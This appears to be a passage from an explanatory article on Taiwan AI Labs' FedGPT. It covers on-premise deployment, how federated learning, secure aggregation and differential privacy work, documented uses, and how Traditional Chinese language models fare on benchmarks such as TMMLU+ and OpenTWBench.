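"On-premise" also describes only where the models run, not what they connect to. The 2025 edition supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI systems to other software, and Taiwan AI Labs gives Gmail, Slack and Google Drive as examples. If a hospital switches on such a link, an agent could send patient details to an American cloud service even though the language model runs on site. Yam News advised buyers to ask where the data and activity records are stored, and who is responsible for maintenance and model updates. These questions are worth settling in a contract, because a technician with remote access could see much of what the server holds.

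### How federated learning works

The "Fed" in FedGPT points to a separate idea. Federated learning lets several organisations train one shared model without pooling their records. A coordinator sends every participant the current model, each participant trains it on its own data, and each returns the changes it would make to the parameters. The coordinator averages these changes, giving more weight to participants with more data:

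new value = old value + (*n*₁Δ₁ + *n*₂Δ₂ + … + *n*ₖΔₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Here *n* is a participant's number of records and Δ is its proposed change. Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records propose raising one parameter by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 200 + 1,200 + 600 = 2,000, and dividing by 10,000 records gives 0.20. If the parameter was 1.00, it becomes 1.20 for everyone. The coordinator does this for every parameter, sends out the new model and starts another round.

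Federated learning helps most when no single hospital has enough cases, as with a rare disease, but it requires sending information derived from patient data outside the hospital. A hospital that only runs FedGPT on its own server has an on-premise system and is not using federated learning. Conversely, a hospital could help train a federated X-ray model and still send its discharge letters to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

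The changes themselves can reveal patient data. Suppose a model multiplies a patient's age by one parameter and adds a second. If a hospital trains it for one step on one patient, the change to the first parameter equals the change to the second multiplied by the patient's age. A coordinator who sees changes of 0.35 and 0.005 can divide one by the other and learn that the patient was 70. Training on many patients at once mixes their contributions, but an attacker can search for records that would have produced the same update. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed both images and text this way in 2019. Many language models also keep a separate row of input parameters for each token, so after one step of plain training, the rows that changed show which words were in the notes.

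Secure aggregation hides each hospital's contribution from the coordinator. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the example, suppose the first and second hospitals share the number 500, the first and third share 70, and the second and third share 900. The first sends 200 + 500 + 70 = 770, the second sends 1,200 − 500 + 900 = 1,600, and the third sends 600 − 70 − 900 = −370. The total is still 2,000, so the average is still 0.20, but the coordinator has not seen any hospital's own figure. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a range so large that the masked figures carry no information on their own. But with only three hospitals, two that share their contributions with each other can subtract them from the total to find the third's.

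The finished model can also memorise patient records, however carefully the hospitals combined their updates. The usual defence is to limit the size of each contribution and add random noise. Differential privacy measures the strength of this protection with a number, ε. In its basic form, adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε. With ε = 0.1 that is about 11%, so the model reveals very little about whether a particular patient was in the data. Stronger protection needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups of hospitals with few records.

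趙 reports that in January 2025 Tu described the platform as leaving data in place while the coordinator combines parameters. The reported description included neither secure aggregation nor added noise, both of which a hospital's lawyer would want to ask about.

### Whether FedGPT is federated

Taiwan AI Labs has worked on federated learning for longer than on language models. The general Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance started on 29 January 2021, with plans for medicine, transport, manufacturing, art and finance. According to Taiwan AI Labs, two medical alliances followed that year. The Taiwan Smart Healthcare Alliance, founded on 1 September, tests medical AI across institutions. The Taiwan Federated Learning Medical Alliance, founded on 4 November, trains models across hospitals without moving patient data. A regional alliance in Kaohsiung, which includes four of the city's large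 medical centres, joined them in 2023.

Tu told a forum in Kaohsiung that by 2025 the medical alliance had produced 161 models across hospitals, in fields including orthopaedics, cardiology and kidney medicine. Tu said doctors were proving them daily in hospitals, but the total does not show how many are in regular use or how well they work. The United Daily News website, udn, lists uses including diagnosis, reading medical images and drug development. Such models are often much smaller than a language model, which makes them easier to train this way.

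At the same forum, Tu presented FedGPT as something hospitals would train, test and run internally. He compared it to a trained employee who serves only one employer and is "not shared with others". This describes an on-premise model well, but it is nearly the opposite of a federated model, whose purpose is to share what is learned from each hospital's data. In *La Razón* in December 2026, Tu used "federative artificial intelligence" to mean bringing AI modules into hospitals and answering there without storing private information on servers, which also describes on-premise use. The lab separates the two in its own work, promoting federated learning with TAIMedimg, a medical imaging company, and leaving FedGPT's development to Yating.

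The best evidence for federated training of FedGPT comes from banking. Tu said at the January 2025 conference that several banks had used the lab's federated platform to train Eagle Eye, a fraud-detection model. Each bank kept its customer data and shared in the result, and Tu said this strengthened "GPT's" ability to recognise types of fraud. He could have meant that the banks trained part of FedGPT together, or that they trained a separate fraud detector that FedGPT can consult. 趙's report does not give the number of banks, what they exchanged or how much the model improved. Federated training of a specialised model alongside FedGPT is therefore plausible, but there is no documented case of several institutions training FedGPT's main language model this way.

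Hospitals could in principle train a large language model together through federated learning. A full update to a 34-billion-parameter model is 68 gigabytes, which every hospital would have to send in every round. Engineers avoid this by freezing the model and training small add-on matrices. For a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 can replace the full update, so the hospital sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Jianyi Zhang and colleagues used this method on Meta's Llama in *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (2023), with the training examples divided among simulated participants. Their code is called FederatedGPT, but the project is American and has no connection with Taiwan AI Labs.

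## FedGPT in use, and tests of Traditional Chinese models, 2024 to 2026

The most publicly documented FedGPT deployment is an administrative assistant at National Dong Hwa University, on Taiwan's east coast. The university and Taiwan AI Labs presented it in January 2025. Taipei Times reported that, in the demonstration, the assistant answered questions about the campus's landscape and animals, popular places for a date, paperwork and counselling.

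The university's president, Hsu Hui-ming, said the university chose an off-cloud system to keep control of its data and to match its research and development capabilities. The second reason is vague, but may mean that the university's researchers, who worked on the assistant with the lab, could keep developing it. Control of the data matters more for questions about counselling than for questions about campus wildlife, because a student who asks where to get help reveals something private.

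The team spent six months adding more than 5,000 documents to the system. If these went into a searchable knowledge base, as the lab's description suggests, the computer processing would have taken hours at most. The team probably spent most of the six months finding the documents, discarding outdated versions and checking answers, and other customers should expect similar work.

University officials said the assistant alone could save 125 workdays per semester on explaining health insurance to international students. At eight hours a day, that is 1,000 hours, or 6,000 enquiries of ten minutes each. A semester has about 90 working days, so the estimate implies that the task had occupied more than one employee full-time. That seems high for one topic and one group of students, and the officials gave the estimate before anyone had measured the actual savings.

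### Other customers and partners

The lab built a financial version of FedGPT for banks. According to 趙, Tu said at the lab's January 2025 conference that a bank needs an assistant for its staff and customers and has no use for a GPT that can gossip. A feature planned for 2025 would summarise current affairs and separate real public opinion from coordinated manipulation, so that a bank could check on the companies it deals with. This builds on the lab's earlier work on disinformation.

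Tu hopes hospitals will run FedGPT, and 潘 lists three uses for it there: summarising medical records, handling spoken handovers between shifts, and building knowledge bases that include images. Handovers require accuracy, since the next shift may act on a misheard dose. 潘 names no hospital that uses FedGPT this way and gives no error rates.

The lab set out to train 100 students at Tamkang University to use FedGPT. The certificate programme ran until June 2026, with online courses and six workshops, and required no programming, according to Tamkang Times. Yating's chairman, Cheen Liao, said Taiwan AI Labs already used FedGPT to automate work between its own departments. The programme gives students practice with a real business system and supplies Yating with graduates who know its product.

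Much of that practice involves AI agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps and can operate other software. FedGPT's AgentTeam tool lets a user connect agents as boxes in a diagram, with little programming. One agent might find the rules on travel expenses, a second fill in the claim and a third check the amounts. Yating's staff use an assistant for expenses, leave and business trips, which can submit some applications itself. A person still needs to approve the result, because an error by such a system can lead to an incorrect payment.

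Yating also claims that its optimised models use up to 94% less energy than large models "under specific test conditions". Neither Yating nor 潘 gives those conditions, which would have to include the larger model, the hardware and the task. The figure is plausible, but the saving could come from choosing a smaller model rather than from Yating's engineering. The arithmetic needed for each token grows roughly with the number of parameters in use, so a model using 30 billion parameters needs about 94% less arithmetic than one using 500 billion.

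FedGPT won a 2027 Taiwan Excellence Award, which 潘 reported in November 2026. The economic affairs ministry's award considers a product's research, design, quality and marketing, and whether it is made in Taiwan. It does not measure how often FedGPT's answers are right.

The August 2026 agreement with the distributor BestCom could matter more for sales. BestCom already sells business hardware and software, and the plan includes training for the partners who would install FedGPT. Yating and the lab had surveyed Taiwanese companies earlier in the year and received 562 valid replies. Yam News reported that 15% of these companies used AI widely in several departments, 44% were running trials, and 41% had not adopted it or were still considering it. Many would presumably rather buy a tested package from a familiar supplier than assemble one.

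### What government agencies use

Named government customers for FedGPT are hard to find, although Dong Hwa is a public university. Ministries can also get AI through TryAI, a Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) platform that meets the government's security rules and lets agencies try AI tools before buying them. MODA says more than 30 agencies use the platform, which offers 32 language models and 20 general tools. The ministry names TAIDE, Gemini and ChatGPT among the models but does not mention FedGPT.

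The health ministry used TryAI to build a tool for meeting minutes, which cut preparation time from 30–40 hours to six. Other agencies use the platform to review reports, research documents and answer questions about procurement law. MODA does not specify which models the agencies used, so the time saved cannot be used to judge whether TAIDE is as useful as its foreign competitors. Taiwan AI Labs could still reach agencies through the platform's marketplace, where Taiwanese firms list specialised tools that staff can try for free and then buy through a joint contract.

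### The exams of 2024

Researchers mostly use multiple-choice exams to compare Traditional Chinese models. *TMMLU+* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2024) contains 22,690 questions in 66 subjects from Taiwanese exams held between 1998 and 2023. The subjects range from school physics to accounting, Taiwanese Hokkien and indigenous culture. Tam's team removed near-duplicates and questions that needed a picture, and shuffled the four options so that guessing would score 25%. Human candidates averaged 68% on the subjects for which the team had their results.

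A second exam, TMLU, is smaller but was designed with more care to avoid leaked questions, which a model may answer from memory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding*, found most of TMMLU+'s questions on a single website, and text from that site in a collection widely used to train models. They therefore took TMLU's 2,981 questions from PDF and Word files, including university entrance papers, civil service exams and the driving theory test. The leak may have had a limited effect, since Tam and colleagues' detection method flagged only 0.48% of TMMLU+'s questions as part of the training data of Qwen-7B, a model from China's Alibaba.

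Both teams found that models tuned for Traditional Chinese trailed those made mainly for Simplified Chinese. On TMMLU+, Qwen-14B scored 50.5% and Taiwan-LLM-13B, one of the models Lin and Chen had built on Llama 2, scored 21.3%. The second score is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a readable answer, so the real gap in knowledge was probably smaller. A fairer comparison is between Qwen-7B, which scored 40.0%, and Breeze-7B, another Taiwanese model, which scored 36.1%. Qwen's developers had trained it on far more Chinese text from the start, and most school physics is the same in both scripts.

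In July 2024 Project TAME (Taiwan Mixture of Experts), a larger local effort, reported much better results. It brought together National Taiwan University, Chang Gung Memorial Hospital, the electronics company Pegatron and other firms. They trained a model on nearly 500 billion tokens from their own fields, using 350,000 processor-hours, about 150 times as many as TAIDE's Llama 3 version took. The head of LegalSign.ai said the model had beaten 89% of human candidates on the previous year's bar exam, Taipei Times reported. It also scored above GPT-4o on that exam. The project put its model 6.8% ahead of Claude Opus and 9.3% ahead of GPT-4o across nearly 3,000 questions from 39 tests. By the project's own count, local training with enough text and computing could beat the best foreign models of the time on local exams.

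FedGPT's makers made a similar claim six months later. According to 趙, the 34-billion-parameter FedGPT Pro beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on TMMLU+, as well as "TW-Llama3", a 70-billion-parameter model that was probably TAME's. 趙 calls TMMLU+ a test of financial knowledge, so the lab probably used only its finance subjects. With retrieval switched on, many of FedGPT's results also exceeded GPT-4's. This result is weaker evidence of FedGPT's ability, because retrieval let it look up information during the test, and 趙 does not report that GPT-4 had access to the same documents. 趙's article gives no scores.

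iKala, the company behind TMMLU+, updated the exam to version 1.1 in September 2026, according to an article it supplied to Business Next. By then, newer models had made the 2024 rankings obsolete.

### OpenTWBench

The largest current test is OpenTWBench, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026. They criticize most Chinese-language tests because a model can do well on them even if it can't answer questions about Taiwan's Labor Standards Act or how a Taiwanese pharmacist gets a licence.

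Its first part contains 255,854 questions in 148 subjects from fifteen years of national exams. Because Taiwan's examiners reuse questions, the team could check the official answers against each other. The answers agreed in 99.91% of 31,312 groups of repeated questions. The team later withdrew 2,180 questions that made no sense without a missing picture or passage. To keep costs down, most models answer a fixed sample of about 22,000 questions.

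The second part has 1,696 questions about everyday Taiwan, such as who designed the Weiwuying arts centre and whether passengers may drink water on the metro. A language model drafted them from Taiwan.md, a collection of volunteer-written articles, and another model checked each answer against its source article. The team then kept only the questions that at least one of seven models got wrong.

On 14 October 2026, Google's Gemini models held the first three places on both parts. The table gives a selection of scores.

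| Model | Developer | Parameters | National exams | Everyday Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gemini score | Google | Not public | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | 675 billion | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 31 billion | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 80.1% (estimate) | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | Meta | 70 billion | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gemma-3-4B-T1-it | Twinkle AI, Taiwan | 4 billion | 46.5% | 46.2% |
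| Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | TAIDE | 8 billion | 16.5% | 38.8% |

TAIDE's exam score is misleading because the test counts an answer as wrong unless its final letter is inside a special marker, and TAIDE used the marker in only 32.2% of its exam answers. When Huang and colleagues accepted letters found elsewhere in the text, TAIDE scored 47.9% on the exams and 55.4% on questions about everyday Taiwan. They tested the February 2025 version of TAIDE, which is two releases behind the current one. They do not list FedGPT among the Taiwanese models they tested.

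Local training seems to help with everyday knowledge. Twinkle AI's small model nearly matched a Llama model seventeen times its size on questions about everyday Taiwan, but scored 20 points lower on the exams. Under the lenient marking, the seven Taiwanese models ranked on average 15.6 places higher on those questions than on the exams, while the other models ranked about one place lower. Huang and Chen belong to Twinkle AI and to APMIC, another Taiwanese developer, so they have an interest in this finding. They have published the questions and the data behind the scores, so others can check it.

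The team's first prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲 (*jia*), the first in a traditional Chinese series used much like A, B, C and D. Mistral Large 3 followed the example and answered 甲, 乙, 丙 or 丁. The marking software could not read these answers, and the model came last with 58.2%. When the team removed the character and asked for A, B, C or D, the same model scored 83.9% and came first among the models tested at that point. Qwen3.8 lost only 17 answers out of 60,389 to the faulty prompt, so the prompt changed the order of the models as well as their scores. A vendor's claim to have beaten a rival by a few points therefore means little without the prompt and the marking rules.

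### The ministry's own ranking

The best outside evidence about a model from FedGPT's makers is a government test in September 2026. Yating's 30-billion-parameter model came fourth of 188, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to 吳 (2026), in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*. 吳 does not use the name FedGPT, but Yating develops FedGPT, so the tested model is probably the one in FedGPT or a close relative.

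According to *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果* (邱, 2026), the test took its questions on language and society from the last five years of university entrance exams. It added questions on "Taiwan values", on points where Taiwan's parties agree with each other and disagree with China. The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, gave the example of the media's relationship to government, where the Taiwanese answer is that the press acts as a watchdog.

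Fourth place is impressive for a model that could run on one server, and surprising because models of about that size scored some 30 points below the leaders on OpenTWBench's everyday questions. Yating may have trained its model unusually well on Taiwanese material. Entrance exams also tend to supply passages to read, which helps a small model that can interpret text well but stores fewer facts. Five years of past papers are public, so some models may have trained on them. The ministry has a reason to welcome the result because it wants Taiwanese firms to export such models, though three American models still ranked higher.

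### What the exams leave out

TMMLU+ and OpenTWBench do not test a model's politics or how well a system protects private data. The ministry's values questions and Ko's sovereignty test both cover politics, but a model can pass both and still include a mainland account of history in a summary that nobody tested.

Multiple-choice exams also miss many errors that matter in an office. Taiwan's official calendar counts from 1912, so the year 115 is 2026. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 converted it to 2027 when the prompt gave the number without the calendar's name. The model also invented a Chinese character while writing the name of Zuoying railway station. A booking system would reject the invented station name but accept the wrong year, so a traveller could end up with a ticket for the wrong date. *VisTW*, by Tam, Shih and colleagues, adds 141 questions about Taiwan with free-form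 answers and deducts marks for stray Simplified characters, which a multiple-choice test cannot detect.

### Whether to build on Chinese models

Developers who want to run a model on a customer's server usually start from an open-weight model, and the strongest of these come from China. This is awkward in Taiwan, where a major argument for local models was that they would keep out Chinese political content.

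The argument for using Chinese models became stronger in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models until it had an export licence. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide, and the restriction lasted until 30 June. In *當 Fable 一夜被關掉*, iamhlb (2026) argues that this will happen again and that Taiwan has no say in who gets access. Chinese open-weight models have become cheap and good enough for real work, and nobody can switch them off from abroad once they are downloaded. The essay recommends that Taiwan maintain its own text, tests and selection process so that it can replace the base model whenever it needs to.

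The objection is that political content can survive retraining. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) examined models that Japanese companies had made from Chinese ones and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by China's standards. Lin, the digital minister, said more generally that a model usually reflects the views of the country that trained it. A developer can train a model to stop giving such answers, but can correct only the ones it finds.

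Tai Hao-chun, an associate professor at Shih Hsin University, told Newtalk that no country needs to build every layer of its AI, from chips to models, and that Taiwan should first work out where it is strong and weak. Under this view, Taiwan could use a foreign base model if it found that kind of dependence acceptable.

Among models small enough to run on one server, those from outside China seem to perform about as well as those from China. Google's Gemma 4 did slightly better than China's Qwen3.8 on OpenTWBench's exams and tied with it on questions about everyday Taiwan. China's largest open models are stronger, but few hospitals could run them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it would fill the memory of ten H200 processors, whereas FedGPT's standard AgentTeam edition needs one. Avoiding models from China may be a greater disadvantage for programming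 or long agent tasks, which OpenTWBench does not yet cover.
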